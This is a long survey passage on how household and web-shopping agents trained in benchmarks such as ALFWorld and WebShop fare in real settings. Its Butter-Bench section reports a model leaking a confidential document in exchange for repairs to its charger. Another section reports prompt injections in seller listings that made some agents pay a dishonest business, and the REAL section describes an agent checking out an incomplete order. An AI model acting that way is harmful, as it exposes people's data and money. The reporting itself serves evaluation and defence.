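A vision-language model may also describe a picture accurately but leave out what the agent needs. *PRISM* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by connecting two models. One describes the image. The other generates questions about what the description is missing for the task, uses the answers to rewrite it, and then chooses the next action.

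With a small Qwen3 model choosing the actions, this raised the ALFWorld success rate from 69% to 75%. Simply giving the image model the goal lowered the rate to 64%, apparently because the model then described objects that weren't there. Questions written for ALFWorld raised it to 77%, and replacing the image model's answers with perfect ones added nothing. That suggests the image model was accurate enough when asked about the right things. But there were only 134 unseen games, so a difference of 6 points is about eight games.

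The questions the model generated did slightly worse than the prepared ones, partly because they were based on how real kitchens work. When the task was to heat something, the generated questions were about an oven or a stove, but only a microwave works in ALFWorld.

The best version from Aissi and colleagues, which used a different language model and reinforcement learning, reached 80% without help from the text game in training. That is close to the 82% and 86% reached by two other agents that see images but had that help.

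In other tests, models also understand household tasks better than they locate objects. In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026), GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86 to 92 on recognising the main goal of ALFRED tasks, but 38 to 64 on matching objects to what is in the image. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 78 on the object test after training on demonstrations. The three commercial models are now out of date, so current ones may do better.

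Text is not always easier for a model than images. *VisGym* (2026) presents four puzzles both as pictures and as text drawings. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high with text, but every model did better with pictures on a matchstick-equation puzzle, where the text drawing distorted the digits. ALFWorld's text helps because it names the objects outright, whereas an agent in a real kitchen has to recognize them.

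### How much of a household the visual version includes

An agent given ALFWorld's images may still rely on text instead, because the environment can supply a written description with each image. *GTR-Turbo* (2025), which presents a way to train vision-language agents, removes the descriptions for this reason. Xu and colleagues report that some earlier "visual" agents received written feedback that could list newly visible objects, whereas RoboAgent received only a signal that its last action had worked or failed. Scores from these set-ups aren't directly comparable.

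Agents in the recent work with images also usually keep ALFWorld's short commands. RoboAgent, for example, heats a mug with one command and lets the software handle the movements. In EB-ALFRED, though, it has to cool an apple by putting it in the fridge and taking it out again. It succeeded on 67.0% of tasks there, and about half of its failures came from not recognising an object or not understanding which object a description meant. Another 17% came from low-level control, and some of these may reflect faults in the simulator rather than realistic problems, such as when an agent stands next to an object but can't use it.

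Skill in one simulator may not carry over to another. On EB-Habitat, a different set of household tasks in EmbodiedBench, RoboAgent's success rate was 22.3%, while untrained GPT-4o's was 59.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to unfamiliar objects and less realistic images. A real home would also look different from the training images, although its objects would look real.

Xu and colleagues tried their approach on a real scene, with toy kitchen utensils on several tabletops. A person took the photographs and carried out the model's commands. The trial shows that the model can plan from real images, but it does not test whether a robot could carry out the plan.

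### Language models in charge of real robots

Many robots now divide the work much as BUTLER did. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model to plan and a separate model to control the robot's movements. Figure's planner has 7 billion parameters, the same size as many of the agents trained in ALFWorld. Sharrock and colleagues argue that the movement model is what limits current demonstrations such as folding clothes. If they are right, the kind of planning that ALFWorld teaches will matter more once robots can handle objects better.

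Sharrock and colleagues tested planning alone by using a wheeled robot with no arms. A language model could make it drive to a point on a map, take a photo or send a message. The job was to deliver butter in an office. Each model attempted five smaller tasks from this job and one complete delivery, five times each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time, while three people steering the robot with the same tools averaged 95%.

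Navigation was harder than in ALFWorld, where one command takes the agent to the fridge. In a task that limited each move to four metres, the models often chose points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring the walls. Extra training for robotics didn't solve the problem, as Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini for robots, averaged 27%. Thirty attempts per model is a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the gap between 40% and 95% is too large to be due to chance.

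Planning can work much better in simpler settings. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning method and tests it in ALFWorld and on a real robot arm. The method combines several small models, each trained in a different setting, and adjusts the mixture when the agent enters a new one. On the arm, it succeeded 91.5% of the time in familiar settings and 74.6% in unfamiliar ones.

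Their results also show that a ranking from ALFWorld may not hold for a robot. In familiar ALFWorld settings, the older planning method SayCanPay beat another, FLARE, by 51.5% to 21.2%. On the arm, FLARE was slightly ahead in familiar settings and far ahead in unfamiliar ones (36.0% to 7.8%). The arm's tasks differed from ALFWorld's chores, so the move to real hardware may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

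*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, is the widest recent review of household robots. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain judged laundry folding and tidying to be closest to real use, since robots had done both with reasonable reliability in homes they had not trained in. For the other tasks they examined, there was almost no evidence that robots could work in a new home. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider this less of a problem because a robot can work while its owner is out.

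Cooking was the furthest from ready. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta. Even when tidying or doing laundry, robots still had trouble with unfamiliar appliance controls and objects in unexpected states, such as a nearly full dishwasher or dishes with dried food on them. ALFWorld's text game does not have these difficulties because every microwave works the same way and one command cleans any dish.

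### What no version of ALFWorld includes

Neither the text game nor the 3D simulator includes people. In one of the butter tasks, the user had moved away from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where to go. All six models failed every time. In another, the robot had to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter, and the models did so in only 3 of 30 attempts. Grok 4 once announced its arrival and returned to its charging dock six seconds later.

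People also want to keep some things private. Sharrock and colleagues made it appear to a model that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on a colleague's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have recognised the document as confidential.

ALFWorld's standard goals also leave out ambiguous requests. Any object of the named kind will do, so the agent never needs to ask which one the user means, and it has no command for asking. Human instructions are less precise, and about 9% of RoboAgent's failures in EB-ALFRED came from ambiguous wording. In one case, the instruction asked for a "bottle" and the agent chose a soap bottle, but the task required a spray bottle. In a home, it would often be sensible for the agent to ask which object the user means.

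ALFWorld also doesn't simulate breakage or injuries. An agent can fail to pick up a glass, but it can't drop and shatter it. The game checks whether a mug is hot when that is part of the goal, but a hot mug can't scald anyone or damage a table. An agent could therefore complete every heating task without learning to keep a hot drink away from a child.

Finally, an agent can undo almost any mistake it makes in ALFWorld's chores. It can close a drawer it has opened, take back an object it has put down, and cool something it has heated. Slicing can't be reversed, but ALFWorld leaves out ALFRED's slicing tasks. With the real robot, Sharrock and colleagues saw a model drive too close to some stairs and go off the edge while trying to photograph them to warn people. A comparable mistake in ALFWorld uses up a few of the agent's 50 steps, so an agent that learns there by trial and error has little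 reason to become cautious.

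## From the simulated store to live shopping sites

A shopping agent needs no camera or arms, so researchers can move it from simulation to the real setting far more easily than they can move a household robot. In 2022, Yao and colleagues sampled 100 of WebShop's test requests and ran three of their agents on amazon.com and ebay.com without further training. They also asked crowdworkers to shop on both sites, and scored the purchases by hand using WebShop's reward formula.

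Each cell gives the task score, then the success rate.

| Shopper | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (paste the request, buy the first result) | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation agent | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
| Imitation plus RL agent | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People (experts in WebShop) | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

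The trained agents' task scores were about the same on all three sites, though they made fewer perfect purchases on eBay. Yao and colleagues conclude that what an agent learns in WebShop carries over to real websites. They think eBay was harder because it doesn't allow some of WebShop's product categories, such as food, and because its search engine sometimes found nothing for a long query. The agents took less than 8 seconds per episode on Amazon, compared with an average of 815 seconds for the crowdworkers.

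The agents' performance may have differed more than their scores did. The scores in the WebShop column come from the automatic formula, which tends to be stricter than scoring by hand. If the researchers scored more generously on the live sites, the agents shopped somewhat worse there than in WebShop.

### The adapter between the agent and the site

Yao and colleagues wrote scripts that translated between WebShop and the live Amazon and eBay sites, so the agents never saw the sites' own pages. At each step, a commercial scraping service fetched the live page, and the scripts extracted the title, price, options and other details. The scripts then rebuilt these as a page in the plain-text format the agent had used in WebShop, and worked out which actions WebShop would allow there. When the agent chose an action, the scripts converted it into the web address of the next page on the real site.

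Only searches and requests to open a product reached the real site. The scripts recorded every option click and the final "Buy" for scoring, but didn't send them to the site. This sensibly prevented an experimental agent from ordering 100 products, but it also meant that the agent never put anything in a basket, filled in an address or paid. Choosing a size on a real product page can also change the price or show that the size is sold out, and the agent could not see these changes.

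Yao and colleagues print one Amazon episode, which uses the familiar request for white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches. The imitation agent searched, opened a product, read its features, went back and searched again with slightly different wording. It selected the white option on another product and bought it. Yao and colleagues note that the agent still explored as it had in WebShop. But the title of the product it bought lists the size as 36 by 72 inches.

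### Did the agents really beat the rule?

Yao and colleagues write that the RL agent beat the rule on Amazon "by large margin", which is true of the task score but not of the success rate. With 100 requests for each, the margin of error for the difference between 25% and 19% is about ±11 points, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance, and the imitation agent's 8-point lead could be too. All the agents had the same requests, so comparing them request by request might show whether these differences are due to chance, but the paper gives only totals.

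On eBay, the agents' lead of 14 points is larger than its margin of error of about 9.

The gaps in task score are much less likely to be due to chance. The RL agent led by 20 points on Amazon and by 31 on eBay, while the margin of error for a difference between two averages of 100 purchases can't be much more than 14. This is because each purchase earns between 0 and 100 points, so the standard deviation of the scores can't be much more than 50.

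The agents' lead over the rule shrank on Amazon because the rule's success rate was double what it had been on WebShop. Yao and colleagues suggest that Amazon has a better search engine, but the detailed scores don't fit this explanation well. The rule's Amazon purchases had fewer of the requested attributes than its WebShop purchases (45.6% against 66.6%) and were more often the wrong type of product. Yet the rule scored 38.0 on options, although it never selects any. The scorers probably gave credit when a listing was already for the right size or colour, which WebShop's formula doesn't do. If so, the RL agent's 47.0 on options would be less impressive, since it is only 9 points more than the rule got without selecting any.

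Failed searches may also explain part of the agents' lead on eBay. The rule met the price limit in only 67% of its attempts there, while both agents did so in about 97%. If eBay's search engine often returned nothing for a pasted request, many of the rule's attempts would have ended without a purchase. To avoid this, the agents only needed to write queries that returned some results.

As in WebShop, RL raised the attribute score on both live sites but lowered the option score. On eBay, for example, the attribute score rose from 60.2 without RL to 69.1 with it, while the option score fell from 52.3 to 39.5.

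The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that an agent trained in WebShop can search an unfamiliar catalogue and find products that fit a request better than the first result does, provided that someone converts the pages into WebShop's format. This is good evidence that the agent had learned more than the quirks of one search engine, but it doesn't show that the agent could use a shopping site without that conversion.

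### What live sites add

The conversion removed most of what makes a live site difficult for a program. Live pages are much longer and less regular than WebShop's. Current agents usually read a page as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, the outline of headings, links and buttons that a browser prepares for screen readers. The tree leaves out how things are arranged on the screen, and a screenshot doesn't show which element a click will reach. The layout may also change while the agent is deciding what to do.

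Agents on live sites also face interruptions. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents to operate an Android phone by tapping and typing, mentions pop-ups and pages that don't finish loading. *WAREX* (Kara and colleagues) measured the effect of such problems by placing a tool that imitates common failures between the agent and the test websites. Success rates fell significantly on all three benchmarks. Training a small Qwen3 model on examples of agents recovering from failures then raised its rate of recovering from errors by 88.9% in relative terms. Agents therefore seem able to learn to recover, but they can't practise this in WebShop because its pages always load.

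On a site with logins, the result of a click may depend on things the agent can't see on the page, such as whether it is logged in and what it did earlier in the session. A login that worked yesterday may have expired.

The product that a request describes may also sell out or go up in price, so a test with a fixed answer becomes less accurate over time. Many shops rank results by the shopper's location and past purchases, so two agents that type the same query may see different results.

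Finally, some sites block automated visitors. When Bai and colleagues tested their phone agent on web-shopping tasks, newegg.com often refused it access and costco.com prevented it from pressing Enter. Neither problem had occurred in an earlier study with the same tasks. Bai and colleagues give this as the main reason why some of their shopping scores fell slightly below that study's, and they expect any method to score lower now than it did in March 2024. An agent's score on a live site can therefore drop even though the agent hasn't changed. (Whether an agent is allowed to visit a site at all is a legal question as well as a technical one.)

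Later benchmarks bring back some of these difficulties while keeping others out.

### Comparing prices across four shops

For *WebMall* (2025), Peeters, Steiner and colleagues built four working online shops with different designs, menus and product categories. The shops hold 4,421 electronics offers from a large public archive of web pages. Because the offers come from many real sellers, the same graphics card may have a different title, description and price in each shop.

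The 91 tasks include finding every offer for a named processor, finding the cheapest Samsung phone of a certain model, and finding processors that fit a given motherboard. Some tasks require the agent to put products in the basket and complete the checkout form. With Yao and colleagues' scripts, agents did not have to do either. The agent has up to 50 steps. It fails a search task if it misses a correct offer or includes a wrong one.

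The table gives completion rates from the current version of the paper. "Notes" means the agent could keep a written record of what it had found.

| Task | GPT-5.4, page outline | GPT-5.4, outline and notes | GPT-5.4, screenshots only | Qwen 3.6 Plus, outline and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific product | 69% | 65% | 64% | 69% |
| Cheapest product | 54% | 63% | 37% | 54% |
| Vague request | 64% | 55% | 36% | 44% |
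| Basket and checkout | 100% | 100% | 79% | 86% |
| Whole purchase | 63% | 75% | 25% | 75% |

With the page outline, GPT-5.4 completed every basket and checkout task. These steps, which the 2022 experiment left out, are thus the easiest part of shopping for a recent model, at least in a shop that doesn't obstruct it. Finding and comparing products remains hard, as it was in WebShop. When searching for specific products with the outline, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 90% and a recall of 80%, so it missed suitable offers more often than it returned unsuitable ones.

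Small differences in the table don't mean much. The rates for whole purchases are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that there were only eight such tasks, so the difference between 63% and 75% would be one task. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

Agents have to process a lot of text to read real pages. With the outline alone, GPT-5.4 averaged 25 steps, 148,000 input tokens (about 5,900 per step) and $0.40 per task. Screenshots were cheaper but less reliable. Qwen 3.6 Plus completed hardly any tasks with screenshots alone, because it kept clicking on elements that were out of view or no longer there.

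WebMall still has fixed stock and prices, and its shops have no reason to turn an agent away.

### Copies of well-known sites

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) contains copies of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Uber. Its 112 tasks require the agent to find information, change something on the site, or both. For example, an agent might have to book a place to stay and message the owner about an earlier visit.

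The copies look and work much like the originals, but the researchers kept all the data fixed, including dates, prices and availability. They also logged the agent in beforehand and removed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. Settings let them create problems on purpose, such as slowing the site down or making the search for a driver fail. Some tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent should report this instead of claiming success.

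A program scores actions by checking whether the changes in the site's stored data during the episode match a list of required changes. A language model grades written answers against a rubric. The check on stored data is harder to fool than a search for certain words in the agent's answer. But every required value must match exactly, so an agent that had done the task would fail if the list contained a mistake.

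The best model in the main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks, while people with three minutes per task completed 96%. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may do much better. One failure that Garg and colleagues describe would be impossible in WebShop, where a purchase contains only one product and there is no basket to check. An agent had to buy two items from the copy of Amazon, but it clicked the wrong button for the second one. The basket showed only one item, but the agent checked out anyway, apparently relying on its memory of what it had tried to do.

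### Correcting the scores in WebArena

WebArena is an older set of working websites that researchers run on their own computers. It includes a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. Its 812 tasks are among the most widely used for testing web agents, but several groups have found errors in the scoring.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) examines the 229 tasks that three different models all failed, out of the 684 that don't involve the map site. About 134 of the 229 had a mistake in the task or its scoring. If no agent can pass such tasks, the highest possible score is about 80%. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports corrections to 71 tasks with wrong labels. In the audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 5 of the 23 failed WebArena runs were really successes. In one, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but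 the scoring program rejected the answer.

Runs that pass by mistake have received less attention than runs that fail by mistake. The audit covered only failed runs, so it could not find any mistaken passes. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has the same bias. Its reviewers recheck every failure and may change it to a success, but they leave recorded successes as they are, so their corrections can only raise a score. Mistaken passes were possible in 176 WebArena tasks, where the scoring program originally checked only whether the answer contained certain text. An agent could pass these tasks by giving the right answer along with some wrong ones.

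*WebArena Verified* (2025) corrects the benchmark after a check of all 812 tasks. It clarifies ambiguous instructions and replaces the simple text search with comparisons that recognise different ways of writing the same value. If a task involves changing something, the new scoring program checks the site's own records. The agent must also answer in a fixed format, which, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, includes the type of task and a status such as "success" or "not found". This makes scoring more reliable, though an agent can now fail by choosing the wrong label.

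*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports some scores on the corrected version. Before the agents had learned from experience, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 48% of a sample of 46 shop-administration tasks, and a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters completed 56% of 27 forum tasks. On *WebArena-Pro*, a harder collection of 300 tasks on 20 websites, the best agent tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 37%.

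### Scoring agents on live sites

Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. It extends Mind2Web, an earlier benchmark that used saved copies of real pages. Researchers can't check the database of a website they don't run to see whether an agent succeeded, and the right answer may change from week to week, so they need a person or a language model to judge each run.

*StructAgent* (2026) reports how often such a judge agreed with people. In its tests on Mind2Web tasks, a Qwen3.5 model used each task's key points, selected screenshots and the agent's actions to decide whether the agent had succeeded. It agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs. In the other 21, it failed 14 successful runs and passed 7 unsuccessful ones. These mistakes partly cancel out, so the measured success rate was only 4.7 points too low. But the judge would skew a comparison between two agents if one agent's mistakes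 were easier to spot than the other's. If its verdicts were used as the reward in RL, training would also reinforce the actions in the runs it wrongly passed.

In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, another live-web benchmark. They found ambiguous tasks and differences in how researchers ran the test, which make published scores hard to compare. Their version of the benchmark has clearer rules.

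The sites themselves cause further errors. AssistantBench asks questions that an agent must answer by searching the open web. On Princeton's *AssistantBench Leaderboard*, two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, scored only 39% and 35%. In the audit of failed runs, 5 of the 23 from AssistantBench failed because the task could not be completed, for reasons such as a search engine that no longer worked. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, switched to Google and met a CAPTCHA, which a person might have solved. The benchmark recorded a failure, which is accurate as a measure of whether the agent can do the job today but misleading as a measure of how well it searches.

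### Whether WebShop scores predict the others

The Amazon and eBay experiment offers some direct evidence that WebShop scores predict performance elsewhere. On all three sites, the rule had the lowest task score, followed by the imitation agent, the agent with added RL, and people. But the experiment compared only three agents, all from 2022, and the gap between the two trained ones was small enough to be due to chance.

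Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran many of the same recent models on both WebShop and WebArena-Verified, but they were studying how agents learn from failure and did not calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. Their WebShop results also show how much scores depend on the set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol began with an average score of 31 on 80 requests, well below the 45.6 that Yao and colleagues' rule of buying the first result earned on the full test. In HarnessX, the older GPT-5.4 made perfect purchases for 55% of requests before any revisions. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at shopping, so the prompt, step limit or choice of requests probably explains most of the difference. WebShop scores can't predict much unless the set-up stays the same.

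Even a close match between the two rankings would be hard to interpret, because stronger models tend to do better on most tests, whether or not the tests have anything in common. Testing one model on WebMall or REAL before and after training in WebShop would be more informative. Xi and colleagues did this with text environments and found that most of the improvement from training in one environment did not carry over to the others. Real shopping pages resemble WebShop more than a text game does, so the gains might be larger there, but the agent would also have to learn to read the pages without an adapter.

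## What deployed shopping agents face that WebShop leaves out

Even an agent that could read any live page would face situations that never arise in WebShop. WebShop's sellers wrote their listings before any agent shopped there, so they weren't trying to influence agents. Each request includes every condition that counts towards the score, and nobody loses money when the agent buys the wrong product.

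### Choosing among suitable products

If ten shirts meet a WebShop request, the agent earns the full reward for buying any of them. The choice may still matter to the customer, and it does matter to the sellers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied this kind of choice in a mock store called ACES. The store shows eight products, copied from Amazon, in two rows of four. The agent sees a screenshot and picks a product. In the prompt, the researchers tell the agent that the customer has no particular requirements and ask for something that would suit a typical person.

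Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of a shopping page for each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because the labels were random, a label's measured effect can't be due to better products having it more often.

They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives each product $j$ a score $U_j$, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews and of the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses product $j$ is

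$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by $e^{1.06}$, or about 2.9. The table shows how single changes affect how often the agent chooses a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for the top row and the lower price are calculated here from the published estimates.

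| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row raised a product's chance of being chosen far more than a 10% discount did. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 from the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the two on the right, so no single position was best for all three models.

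Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they got a plain text list without a screenshot. A model update can also change which position an agent prefers. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. These are all 2025 models, so the exact figures probably don't hold for current ones. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that agents are more biased than people, who also favour the top of a page.

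Some of the agents' choices were plainly mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than others that were otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29% of the time. The newest models hardly ever failed when the prompt specified a budget, colour or brand, the kind of condition WebShop tests. WebShop's price term checks only whether a product is within the limit, so an agent trained there has no reason to look for the cheapest suitable one.

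### Sellers who rewrite their listings

Sellers can respond to these habits. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI model a screenshot of the store, one product's features and the competitors' market shares. They asked it to rewrite that product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features, then repeated the same 200 shopping trials with the new description.

The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the rewrites had no measurable effect, but in six of the 24 combinations of product type and buyer, changing a few words raised the share by 9 to 24 points. The experiment covers only one seller rewriting one listing once, and the gains might cancel out if every seller did it.

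### Dealing with selling agents

A shop may also have its own agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The buying agent searches, messages businesses to learn their prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. Its score is the order's value to the customer minus the price, and an order that lacks any requested item or amenity is worth nothing.

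When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries, and worse still when the list of results was longer. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, increasing the number of results from three to 100 lowered the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

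The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. They did so 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn that businesses would compete on speed instead of quality.

That conclusion may be a little strong. The three businesses were identical in the companion test of list position, and if they were identical here too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. But taking the first offer would hurt the customer when a better one is still on its way, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit explains part of the damage from longer lists.

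### False claims and hidden instructions

Deployed shopping agents will meet some sellers who lie in their listings. Bansal and colleagues let businesses put fake awards, invented customer numbers or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, text written to look like instructions to the agent. An agent reads both the listing and its user's request as text, so it can mistake instructions in the listing for instructions from the user.

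These manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger injections had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often made GPT-4o and two small open models send all their payments to the dishonest business. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or invented popularity.

The results for the stronger models are encouraging, but the test used a fixed set of texts. A real attacker can keep rewriting an instruction until it works, and even a low success rate is enough if many agents visit the page.

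WebShop can't train an agent to doubt false product claims, because its scoring treats listings as accurate. If a seller falsely described a cream as fragrance-free and that phrase was on the product's hidden attribute list, an agent that relied on the claim would earn full credit.

### Requests that leave things out

People seldom describe everything they want. In autumn 2026, Visa sent 22 personal AI agents to shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips each. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or didn't know what to ask, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. Visa has a commercial interest in agent payments and tested only three kinds of product, so the figure is a rough guide.

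An agent that doesn't ask about the customer's preferences has to guess them, and the ACES results show that its choices then vary by model. Given the same eight fitness watches and no stated preferences, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Adding a preference for low prices to the prompt made the agents much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, so even a short answer from the customer can change what the agent buys.

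Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A simple calculation, using the way Bansal and colleagues score an order, shows when a question is worth the trouble. Let $V$ be what a suitable product is worth to the customer, $P$ its price and $p$ the probability that it suits them. Buying at once has an expected benefit of $pV - P$. If the agent asks first and buys only when the product suits, the expected benefit is $p(V - P)$. The difference, and so the value of the question, is

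$$p(V - P) - (pV - P) = (1 - p)P$$

Suppose a $400 TV is worth $800 to the customer if it suits them and nothing if it doesn't, and the agent estimates an 80% chance that it will. Buying at once is worth $240 on average and asking first is worth $320, so the agent should ask unless the interruption would bother the customer more than losing $80. If the agent couldn't ask and the chance were below 50%, it shouldn't buy the TV.

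A clarifying question is worth less when the customer can return the item. If returning the TV costs $20, a wrong guess loses $20 instead of $400, and the question is worth only $4. A sensible agent would therefore ask more questions before a final sale than before a purchase with free returns.

None of this matters in WebShop, where the agent can't ask questions and loses nothing by making a doubtful purchase. There seems to be little evidence on how often deployed agents decline to buy when they should. Visa's result doesn't separate agents that sensibly gave up from those that bought the wrong thing.

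### Approving and paying

Companies have so far dealt with the risk of bad purchases mainly by asking the customer to confirm. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Users had to agree to each step, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout and by March had a redesigned service for finding and comparing products.

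OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The service is available first to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, and the card network issues a substitute card number for the payment.

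An approval screen can catch some of the mistakes that WebShop agents make. For example, a customer who saw the product's title could have stopped Yao and colleagues' agent from buying shades in the wrong size. But a customer can't tell from a list of items and a total that a better product was on the next page, or that a hidden instruction had steered the agent.

The check may also become less frequent. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases within set limits on spending, product category or time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). A spending limit caps the loss, but the agent can still buy the wrong thing within it.

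Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some part of their shopping, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

With ChatGPT Wallet, the shop handles returns and customer service, and the card's usual protections cover eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. A working TV that the agent chose badly isn't defective, so the customer would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports tests by the firm QAwerk suggesting that shops' refund processes, checkouts and product data aren't ready for agents.

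According to American Bazaar, Visa plans to settle disputes over agents' purchases much as it settles others, by asking whether the customer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. The rules might have to change for cases where both did their part and something still went wrong, as could happen if an agent misread its instructions. The approval step makes such a dispute harder for the customer to win, because it leaves a record that they authorised the purchase.

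### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An agent also needs access to the shop, and Amazon has gone to court to block one made by the AI company Perplexity. The agent is an optional assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for the user. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past Amazon's barriers. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

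A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, put the injunction on hold and then overturned it on 4 August. The anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon's reading of the law could also have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or product, which might damage Amazon's reputation with customers, but the court found the evidence for this weak.

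The decision is narrow and doesn't give agents a general right to use online shops. It applies to the facts then before the court, and it leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers civil claims for harm. Amazon can also still regulate access through its terms of service for customers.

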